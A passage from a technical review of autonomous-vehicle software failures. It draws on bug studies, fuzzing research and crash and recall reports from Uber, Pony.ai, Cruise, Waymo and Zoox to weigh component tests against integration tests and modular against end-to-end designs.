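*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of the same two projects, did not have the single-file rule. It examined 499 bugs recorded by July 2019 and gave each one a root cause. Only 5 bugs, or 1 percent, came from misuse of another component's interface, and all were in Apollo. Planning had the most bugs of any component, with 27 percent.

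Incorrect configuration caused 27 percent of the bugs. More than half of these prevented developers from building or installing the software, often because of an update to third-party software it depended on. These build and installation faults waste time but cannot cause a collision, because the software never runs.

Garcia and colleagues recorded the programmer's mistake, while the later study recorded what the repair did, so the rise from 1 percent to 6.5 percent doesn't mean that integration got worse. If a planner ignored the age of a pedestrian's track, for example, Garcia and colleagues could reasonably have recorded an incorrect algorithm. The 1 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the single-file rule hides few interface faults. The studies also aren't independent, since they cover overlapping periods and two researchers worked on both.

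### Searching for bugs in the whole stack

Bug reports contain only the problems somebody noticed. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, built DriveFuzz, a program that searches for failures by repeatedly changing a simulated drive until the car does something wrong. It adds vehicles, pedestrians and invisible slippery patches, and changes the weather. It registers a failure if the car hits something, breaks a traffic rule or stands still for more than a minute without a legitimate reason.

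If nothing goes wrong, DriveFuzz scores how badly the car drove:

$$\text{score} = -\left(n_{\text{acceleration}} + n_{\text{braking}} + n_{\text{turn}} + n_{\text{oversteer}} + n_{\text{understeer}} + \frac{c}{d_{\min}}\right)$$

The first three terms count hard accelerations, hard braking and hard turns, and the next two count losses of grip at the rear or front wheels. The last term grows as $d_{\min}$, the smallest distance to another road user, shrinks, and $c$ sets its weight. DriveFuzz keeps the variation with the lowest score and makes it harder. DriveFuzz needs no information about the components.

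DriveFuzz found 17 new bugs in Autoware and 13 in Behavior Agent, a driving program included with the CARLA simulator. It also found 3 in CARLA itself. Of the 30 bugs in the driving software, Kim and colleagues assigned 17 to planning, 8 to perception, 4 to actuation and 1 to sensing. Developers had confirmed 8 of the 30 when the study appeared.

One of the planning bugs involved two layers. Autoware's perception measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and its planner also treated the car as a point. On a straight road this made no visible difference. When the car turned at an intersection partly blocked by a stationary vehicle, the corner of its bumper hit that vehicle. In one series of tests, the collision occurred only when the obstacle was 14.6 to 15.26 metres from the car's starting position, a range of 66 centimetres. Tests that placed the obstacle at one-metre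 intervals could easily miss the collision.

Four other bugs resemble the missing functions in Klamann and Winner's analysis. Autoware's lidar covers all directions and its perception detects vehicles approaching from behind or the side, but the planner considers only objects in front. Behavior Agent has the same gap. Perception works correctly, and a planner test based on a specification that covers only obstacles ahead would not reveal the problem.

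However, many of the 30 bugs look like mistakes that a good component test could find. To save computing time, Behavior Agent's planner checks for obstacles only in the car's current lane, so the car can hit something when it turns into another lane. Testers could find this bug by giving the planner an obstacle in the lane the car is about to enter. Kim and colleagues argue convincingly that some bugs become visible only when all layers run together, but they didn't compare DriveFuzz with component tests, so their results can't show how many of the 30 bugs component tests would have missed.

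The layers did help with diagnosis. Kim and colleagues recorded the messages between components, replayed them, and checked in turn whether the sensors, perception, planning and actuation had worked correctly. This supports the argument that visible outputs help engineers locate faults, even though exposing those faults required testing the whole system.

### Tests aimed at faults between components

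Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, tried to determine how often a single component causes a simulated collision. They ran two existing search programs for six hours each on Pylot, another layered stack. They could not trace 47 of the 98 collisions found by one program, or 190 of the 265 found by the other, to one component. Usually, several components had made errors before the crash.

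This suggests that tests of single components miss a lot, but the figures depend on how large an error must be to count. With a low threshold, several components will seem at fault in almost any crash. Two components can also make errors at the same time without both contributing to the collision.

The same researchers added random errors to one component's output in 100 drives that had previously gone well. About 1 percent of the drives failed when predicted positions were shifted by up to 0.1 metres, 17 percent at up to 0.5 metres, and 45 percent at up to 1 metre. The stack tolerates small random errors fairly well. A constant error, like the overstated distances in the previous section, might do more harm because it does not cancel out over time.

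MoDitector searches for collisions in which only one component makes an error. It found about 217, compared with 79 for the best existing program. Because the search favours these collisions, the higher number does not show how common they are on the road. DriveFuzz's counts have a similar limitation, because its scoring rule favours bugs that show up as rough driving or near misses.

*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes a more direct test of the connections. Testers would corrupt a message between components, for example by deleting a vehicle from perception's output for one second, and then run all their scenarios. If the car's steering and braking commands change but no scenario leads to a safety violation, the scenarios may be too easy, and the testers should look for harder ones. They would choose realistic faults by starting from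 an analysis of the car's hazards.

The proposal could help a team decide whether its integration tests are good enough after an update. But Shin has not tested it experimentally, and some corrupted messages may be harmless because another sensor compensates for them. It is also unclear whether scenarios that expose a single corrupted message would expose the more complicated faults that developers introduce in practice. To find out, researchers would need an open catalogue of real driving-software faults, which Shin calls for.

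*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) begins to catalogue interaction bugs for robots in general. It identified 364 bugs in how robot software interacts with its own parts, its hardware or its surroundings, and analysed 121 of them. It found that a modular architecture complicates configuration and synchronisation. Because the researchers looked specifically for interaction bugs, the number does not show what share of all bugs they represent.

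### What bug counts cannot show

The main gap in this evidence is the lack of a comparable system built without modules. If 12 percent of the repairs in a layered stack concern integration, a single large program for the same roads might have fewer such faults but many more of another kind. The closest comparison is openpilot, a driver-assistance system that Wang and colleagues class as end-to-end. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites a study of 235 openpilot bugs, of which 31 percent concerned its interface with different car models and 26 percent planning and control. So software built around one trained model can still have many interface faults, but openpilot does a different job from Apollo and Autoware, and the studies used different categories.

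Most recorded bugs are also not known to be dangerous. In the 2020 study, 28 percent of bugs directly affected driving, and only 1 percent were explicitly described as safety or security problems. The true share of dangerous bugs is probably higher, because reports of crashes in the perception software rarely include what the car would have done next. But bug counts are a poor measure of safety, because they give a spelling mistake in a manual the same weight as a failure to detect a pedestrian.

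Open-source projects differ from commercial fleets in ways that affect their bug records. Autoware accepts many changes from volunteers, while a robotaxi company can control who changes its code and which cars run it. Companies rarely publish their internal bug records, so outsiders rely mostly on crash and recall records, which cover only failures serious enough to report.

Even a complete bug record would understate the value of component tests, because a fault that a developer's test catches before the project accepts the code may never be recorded as a bug. Faults that the tests miss are more likely to appear later, so even excellent component tests could leave a record full of integration failures. Projects could make their records much more useful by noting which test or drive first revealed each fault and whether an earlier component test should have caught it.

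## What do crashes and recalls show about failures between components?

In the United States, manufacturers report and explain safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, in a Part 573 recall report. A robotaxi recall rarely requires a workshop visit, because the company usually owns the fleet and can install new software itself. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates a small number of crashes in much more depth.

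Recall reports are usually about four pages long, and the standard form has a field for the cause of the defect. In Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), from General Motors' former robotaxi company, that field contains only "NR", for "not reported". Five reports from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have nothing more useful in that field, so readers have to infer the cause from the description of the defect, the chronology and the repair. The reports don't describe the software's architecture either, so it is often unclear whether two functions belong to the same component.

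Most cases still roughly fit one of four types. A component may give the wrong output for an input it should handle. Two components may each follow their design but not work together. Two functions may require the car to do different things, and the wrong one takes priority. Or the specification may omit the situation, so no component has a suitable response to it.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

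On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking down towards a phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It also includes data from the car, which reveal how perception and prediction failed together:

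| Seconds before impact | Perception's label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
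| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves along the car's lane, directly in its path |

The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane would normally receive the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An unknown object had no goal either, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. A few of the woman's earlier positions would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane.

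Perception also made mistakes, since it never labelled her as a pedestrian. But a person pushing a bicycle is hard to classify, and any detector will sometimes revise a label. When perception revised the label of an object, the prediction software in effect treated it as a new object, so a label change meant different things in the two components.

The specification also had a gap because, according to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it could not predict that they would cross unless it had continuously labelled them as pedestrians.

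The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. However, the car did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car would brake at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared only if that could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe.

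The suppressed second looks like the decisive mistake, but it probably made little difference by itself. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was roughly 22 metres from the woman. Uber had also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. Reaching full braking would therefore have taken

$$\frac{7}{5} = 1.4 \text{ seconds,}$$

longer than the car had left. If it had started braking at once within these limits, it would still have hit her at about 55 km/h. Police estimated that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. Without Uber's limits, and ignoring the short time that brakes need to respond, the car could have stopped in

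$$\frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 20.7 \text{ metres,}$$

just before reaching her.

A correct prediction would have made emergency braking unnecessary. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, and braking at 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Engineers had therefore resolved the conflict by disabling the function that would probably have saved her. After the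 crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed.

A simple component test could have revealed the prediction problem if testers had given the predictor an object that moved steadily across the road while its label kept changing. With correct, stable labels, the predictor might well have passed. Road tests did not prevent the crash, even though Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

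### Pony.ai's false alarm, 2021

A Pony.ai test car crashed in Fremont, California, on 28 October 2021 after a much smaller fault. A diagnostic check in its planning software wrongly detected a mismatch between two records of the car's location and shut down the automated driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign on the median, but nobody was hurt.

Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) attributes the false alarm to a rounding error. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so in many programming languages adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. If two routines calculate the same position in different ways, their results can differ in the last digit. A check that requires exact agreement, or allows too small a difference, will then wrongly report a mismatch.

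This fault was inside one component, and a unit test with two almost identical positions could have found it. Random tests might have missed it, because Pony.ai described the combination of conditions as very rare. Engineers corrected the code that evening and installed the correction in all three affected systems the next day.

The consequences also depended on what the rest of the car did after the alarm. As on Ariane 5, a small numerical problem caused harm by triggering a shutdown. UNICARagil's vehicles keep an emergency trajectory ready for such cases, but Pony.ai's report mentions no controlled stop and lists only a repair to the check. If the shutdown still works the same way, another false alarm could cause a similar crash. An integration test that deliberately triggered the alarm in a moving car could have exposed this weakness, even if no one knew about the rounding error.

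Pony.ai filed its report four months after the crash, when NHTSA told the company that it believed the software had a safety defect. Recall records therefore depend on what the regulator and the company consider a defect, as well as how often the software fails.

### Waymo and the school buses, 2025

American drivers normally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past too early.

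Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an interaction between new and old software. The cars already had features to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The failure then happened in four steps:

1. The car stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus.
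2. Using the new prediction method, the software concluded that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature responded by making the car move out of the way.
4. The car passed the bus while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past a school bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October after noticing that its cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that made staying stopped for the bus a higher priority than getting out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

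This case is strong evidence against testing only the component that changed. The priority-vehicle feature had not caused this behaviour before, so testers who looked only at the new prediction method would have had no obvious reason to re-examine that feature. The new method could have been more accurate on average and still caused the failure. But Waymo's report does not describe the tests run before the release, and if Waymo also tested the complete system, those tests missed the problem too.

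A fairly simple integration test would probably have caught the problem. Waymo could have replayed recorded stops behind school buses and checked whether the new software tried to drive away. Replay's usual weakness as a test of planners hardly matters here, because the recorded car is stationary and testers only need to detect the first command to move.

A contract between prediction and planning could have helped only if it addressed this problem, for example by requiring prediction never to treat a stopped car as blocking a school bus whose stop arm was out. Engineers would be unlikely to write that rule unless they already suspected the problem. A rule that the automated car must not pass such a bus, whatever any other function requests, would be easier to think of because it comes directly from traffic law.

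### What the software remembers when it loses sight of something

Uber's software discarded its record of the woman's movement too readily. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had nearly the opposite problem in March 2023, when it hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed in April, the software first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus pulled out from a stop, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and would pull the rear section with it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

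Cruise traced the problem to a release from ten weeks earlier and updated all 300 affected systems within two days of the crash. The fault seems to lie in prediction, although it could also be a mismatch between components if a separate tracker supplied the front section's position. A component test would probably have caught the fault if it included an articulated bus that braked after its front section disappeared from view, but not if both sections stayed visible.

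Waymo had a related failure at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a collision in which the car followed an officer's directions but something then briefly hid the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November 2026 and filed a recall two weeks later. The short public description suggests that the software did not handle the instruction properly once the officer was out of sight. If so, a good way to reveal the fault would be a test in which an officer gives a signal and a truck then passes between the officer and the car. The test should run the complete driving software, because it needs to check whether the car stays put.

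Uber's software needed to keep the woman's earlier positions, while Cruise's needed to give less weight to an outdated estimate of what the front of the bus was doing, so no simple rule for discarding old observations would have fixed all these problems. It could help if the perception component's output included which parts of an object the sensors currently detect and when they last detected the rest. Designers could then test whether the prediction component uses that information sensibly.

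Prediction can also fail when everything is in view. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's front wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 systems and lists no injuries.

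The second collision is a clear example of a systematic failure. A component test that reproduced that exact tow would have caught it, but few testers would have thought of it, and an ordinary integration test would probably not have included it either.

### Poles, water and smoke

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions for such a collision:

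- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the area where cars can drive.
- Perception gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo repaired both the software and the map in the 672 affected systems. Waymo said all four conditions had to be true for the crash to happen, so either repair might have prevented it by itself. The map and perception partly backed each other up, but both were weak in the same place. A pole standing in the drivable part of an alley is unusual, and that may be a common cause of both errors.

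This case supports component testing because separate tests could have found these faults, even though more than one component had to be wrong for the crash to happen. Waymo wrote that its update brought the map up to its own specifications near poles, so checking the old map against those specifications should have found the missing edge. A perception test with wooden poles could have found the low score.

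On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car drove into floodwater. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the road might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. The speed limit there was 40 mph, and the defect concerned faster roads. Testing perception alone would not have prevented the incident, because the error was in how the car responded to what it detected.

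A planner test with a flooded lane as input would have reproduced this behaviour, but testers would have called it a failure only if the specification required the car to stop, not just slow down. As a first remedy, Waymo kept its 3,791 affected systems away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads while it developed a permanent fix.

Zoox, another robotaxi developer, had a problem with detection. In June 2026, one of its empty vehicles entered a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not blocked off with cones. The vehicle braked hard and tried to steer away before stopping. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) lists a software update that improves the vehicle's "existing capability" of detecting and responding to smoke, so Zoox already knew that smoke mattered. Perception tests with thicker smoke and no cones might have shown the limits of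 that capability. The recall covered 105 vehicles, and Zoox found no other event of this kind.

### Functions that keep traffic moving

Cruise's most serious recall involved the function that makes its robotaxis pull over out of traffic. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. The component that detects collisions then misclassified the impact as one from the side, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian forward.

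Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed in November, locates the fault in this collision detection component, which was part of 950 driving systems. Testing the component with data from a person lying in front of the car could have caught the fault, but only if somebody had thought of that situation. Road testing would have been very slow. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the calculation behind the $3/r$ rule, testers would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. After the crash, Cruise knew what to look for and could search its old recordings and run simulations, which took about three weeks.

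Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because they sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) counts 62 instances between late August and early December 2025. In some, the vehicle stopped in front of oncoming traffic, although no collision resulted. Zoox found that its software had mislabelled double-parked vehicles, changed routes unexpectedly, and made poor attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. These causes appear to involve perception, routing and planning respectively, so the 62 instances probably did not all come from the same fault. Component tests could probably have found the labelling errors, but a sudden route change becomes dangerous only through the planner's response to it.

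Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 systems and 13 events. On 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction.

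If a car ahead brakes suddenly, moving into the next lane may be safer than braking, unless that lane is full of workers. Separate component tests could show whether perception recognises the cones and whether the planner avoids the braking car, but only a test with both hazards at once would show which one the software prioritises. However, Waymo's wording does not rule out that some of the 13 events were simply recognition failures.

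Several of these functions make sense in ordinary traffic. A robotaxi should not hold up a bus, block an intersection or stay in a busy lane after a minor bump. Uber's one-second suppression of braking had a similar purpose, since unnecessary hard braking can also be dangerous. Each function could pass its own tests and still cause harm when the car should have stayed still or braked.

Engineers could list every function that can make a stopped car move and test each one in situations where moving would be dangerous. That number of tests is manageable, but testing every possible interaction would take too many, since just twenty functions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The school bus failure involved at least three functions: stopping for the bus, predicting what other road users would do, and clearing the way for priority vehicles.

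### How many of the failures were between components?

The table sorts the cases by the explanation that best fits the public evidence and gives a second reasonable explanation for each. "One component" includes cases with separate faults in several components. The last column is a judgement about the simplest test that a careful team might have run before the failure.

| Case | Best fit | Also reasonable | Would probably have caught it |
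|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian, 2018 | Mismatch | Missing situation | Component test |
| Pony.ai, false alarm, 2021 | One component | Missing situation | Component test |
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | One component | Mismatch | Component test |
| Cruise, pullover after collision, 2023 | One component | Missing situation | Neither |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | One component | Missing situation | Neither |
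| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | One component | Mismatch | Component test |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Conflict | Mismatch | Integration test |
| Zoox, lane lines, 2025 | One component | Conflict | Component test, for some causes |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Missing situation | One component | Neither |
| Waymo, freeway construction, 2026 | Conflict | One component | Integration test |
| Zoox, smoke, 2026 | One component | Missing situation | Component test |
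| Waymo, officer's directions, 2026 | Missing situation | Mismatch | Integration test |

Three of the 12 cases fit best as mismatches or conflicts between components: Uber's crash and Waymo's recalls for school buses and freeway construction. Using the second explanation for some cases could put the count anywhere from one to seven. More detailed reports would narrow that range, but the count would still depend on where each company draws its component boundaries.

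According to the last column, component tests might have caught six of the 12 failures, including Uber's, even though that failure was a mismatch between components. But it is much easier to think of the right test after a crash. Someone who has read about the Tempe crash will naturally suggest testing the predictor with changing labels. In 2018, the same suggestion might not have stood out among thousands of others.

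The 12 cases are not a random sample either. Half involve Waymo, whose very large fleet has more chances to meet rare situations. Like bug records, the reports leave out faults that companies caught before release, so the table shows that both kinds of testing missed some serious failures, but not which kind prevents more.

### Repairs that did not end the failures

Waymo's recall repair addressed a specific conflict, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows that the agency was already investigating the behaviour when Waymo filed the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the repair had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair.

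The repair may still have lowered the rate of incidents, even if more occurred after it, since the faulty release was widely in use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and almost a year passed between the repair and the query. But the repair clearly did not end the problem, so either the original conflict can still occur or something else is causing the cars to pass buses.

The freeway problem also returned. Waymo updated its software in June 2026 to recognise construction zones better and give them more priority, then resumed freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, quoting a new recall report. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three more cars entered coned-off lanes within days.

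Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, dates those three incidents to 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

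Koopman had already argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, after the first freeway recall, that Waymo was repairing problems too hastily. The paper cites three cases in which a quick fix was followed by more incidents: flooded roads, school buses and construction zones. Koopman, who helped develop the method for dividing safety goals that Rushby criticised, argued that a company that put safety first would have begun a thorough investigation after the first construction event on 11 April, without waiting for more.

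The chronology supports some of this criticism. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the six events in April and lifted the restrictions once it had improved its cars' ability to recognize closures, but seven more cars entered closed lanes in May. However, the Phoenix cars had driven past ramp closure signs, while the Bay Area cars had driven between cones. The Bay Area cars may therefore have failed for a different reason, and a more careful repair of the first fault would not necessarily have fixed it.

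Zoox had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its update of 7 November 2025 fixed only some of the lane crossings, and it needed another in December to address further causes. When several faults lead to the same dangerous behaviour, testing the repaired component can confirm that one of them is gone. To find the others, the team has to test the complete software on stopped buses, closed ramps and rows of cones, including arrangements that have not yet caused an incident.

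## Do end-to-end and mixed designs avoid failures between components?

A developer could try to avoid failures between components by no longer designing the connections by hand. Tesla and the British company Wayve train a neural network to drive directly from sensor data. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explains in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that Tesla used to build explicit components because they were much easier to debug. It gave them up partly because the interface between perception and planning was "ill-defined" and could lose critical information. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that learned driving now outcompetes anything engineers can code by hand.

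### What a hand-made interface discards

UNICARagil's vehicles keep only tracked objects whose probability of existing exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent, the planner receives neither radar noise with a probability of 3 percent nor a half-hidden child with a probability of 45 percent, so no improvement to the planner can make the car slow down for the child but not for the noise. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* identifies this kind of thresholding as a common source of lost information.

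Information theory has a general form of the argument. Let $X$ be the sensor data, $Z$ the message that perception computes from it, and $A$ the right action. If $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then

$$I(A;Z) \leq I(A;X)$$

The message can never contain more information about the right action than the sensor data did. Engineers could add the missing probability and the child's posture and gaze direction to the message, but *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that it is very hard to list everything that might matter on every road.

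Another complaint about modular designs is that each component is tuned separately. A detector trained for average precision treats all objects and locations equally, so a distant parked car counts as much as a nearby cyclist. A speaker in Datagen's *Solving Autonomous Driving at Scale* describes engineers optimising perception as a proxy for driving performance, then reworking the interfaces each time one component changes.

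Elluswamy also shows a Tesla moving into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, after its cameras had a clear view of an empty road. Programmers would struggle to specify how bad driving through a puddle is compared with entering an oncoming lane. But this is a stronger argument against hand-written planning rules than against interfaces between components, because a separately trained planner could learn the same trade-off if its input included the puddle.

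The timing argument is stronger. Conventional code takes different branches in different situations, so its delay varies. A single network can do the same amount of computation for every set of images, which makes its delay predictable.

### How joint training changes the interface

In separate training, engineers adjust the detector until its boxes match labelled boxes, and then develop a planner that uses them. Joint training adjusts both according to the final path. Let perception turn sensor data $x$ into a message $z = f_\theta(x)$, and let the planner turn the message into a path $\tau = g_\phi(z)$. The symbols $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the networks' adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss $L$ measures how bad the path is, for example how far it lies from the path a good human driver took. The computer then calculates how a small change to each perception weight would change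 the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau} \cdot \frac{\partial \tau}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor matters most because it measures how much the path depends on each part of the message. If an error about the parked car leaves the path unchanged, the factor is close to zero and training barely corrects the error. An error about the cyclist changes the path, so training adjusts the perception weights too. The computer adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, over a huge number of examples. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common second phase, often in simulation, in which developers reward safety margins and smooth driving instead of similarity to a human driver.

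After joint training, the interface between components still exists, but engineers no longer determine what its messages mean. In a toy system, perception multiplies the true distance to a pedestrian by $a$, and the planner multiplies the result by $b$, so the driving depends only on the product $ab$. With $a = b = 1$, perception sends the distance in metres. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the car drives identically, but perception sends 40 for a pedestrian 20 metres away. If a team then installs the new perception stage with the old planner, whose $b$ is 1, the car will treat that pedestrian as 40 metres away.

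Joint training prevents faults like UNICARagil's two definitions of the yaw angle because the stages learn to fit each other. However, they may then work only with the stages they were trained with. A real message between stages also contains thousands of numbers that nobody has named.

Developers can make some of this readable by training the network to produce extra outputs, such as a list of objects. Elluswamy says Tesla's network can predict objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, and can explain a decision in words, although only the control commands matter for driving. These extra outputs help with debugging, but the path may not depend on them.

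### Planners that disregard what the network detects

*NeuroNCAP* (2024) tested that last point directly by putting two jointly trained research systems, UniAD and VAD, into simulated emergencies built from real recordings. It compared them with a crude rule that replaced their planners but used the objects they detected. The rule brakes if an object lies within 2 metres to either side of the car's centreline and less than two seconds ahead at the current speed (*VaViM and VaVAM*, 2025).

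The rule almost always avoided stationary obstacles, which the jointly trained planners often failed to do. Perception had found the obstacle, but the planner in the same network did not use the information properly. This is an integration failure, even though there was no hand-made interface between perception and planning. VAD's training had penalized paths that contradicted its own detections, but that training did not carry over to these emergencies.

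With the crude rule, the car crashed in every test with a vehicle approaching from the side or head-on, though at lower speeds. At 50 km/h, the rule's corridor is about 28 metres long. If an oncoming car is travelling at the same speed, that gap closes in little more than a second, while braking to a stop takes two. The jointly trained planners hardly reacted either, and crashed in 98 to 99 percent of the head-on tests.

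UniAD and VAD are old designs, and later work has greatly improved them. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) added outputs that score possible speeds for collisions, traffic lights and stop signs. On Bench2Drive's simulated routes, UniAD's score for emergency braking rose by 46.7 points and its score for obeying traffic signs rose from 14 to 55. The abilities that the new outputs addressed improved most, which suggests that copying human paths had not taught the planner to use what the network could already detect.

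### Separate and joint training in closed-loop tests

Few experiments change only the training method. One of the most informative, by Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, kept perception fixed and varied how much of its output reached the planner. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, first trained perception to detect objects and to produce a grid of 10,000 cells covering the car's surroundings. They then froze it, trained a planner on the grid, and repeated this with smaller versions of the grid:

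| Pieces of the grid the planner receives | Routes completed successfully | Open-loop path error (metres) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 |
| 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 |
| 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 |
| 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 |
| 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 |

Discarding information made the car drive much better, up to a point. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits what an ideal planner could do with a message. A real planner learns from a limited number of examples, and Holtz and colleagues suspect that theirs had memorised landmarks. With the full grid, the planner paid attention to distant and irrelevant places and sometimes drove through red lights. The open-loop error showed almost none of the improvement.

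The result weakens the claim that a wider connection is always better, but it doesn't support using lists of boxes, because the successful message was a learned summary of the grid rather than a format engineers wrote. The researchers warn that such a summary may not suit fast motorways, where the car has to see further ahead.

The jointly trained UniAD completed 16.4 percent of the same routes. UniAD learned from a different simulated driver, whose dataset had known labelling errors, and its planner had a different design, so this comparison does not show that frozen perception works better than joint training. With more training routes and a better planner, Holtz and colleagues' system reached 72.7 percent.

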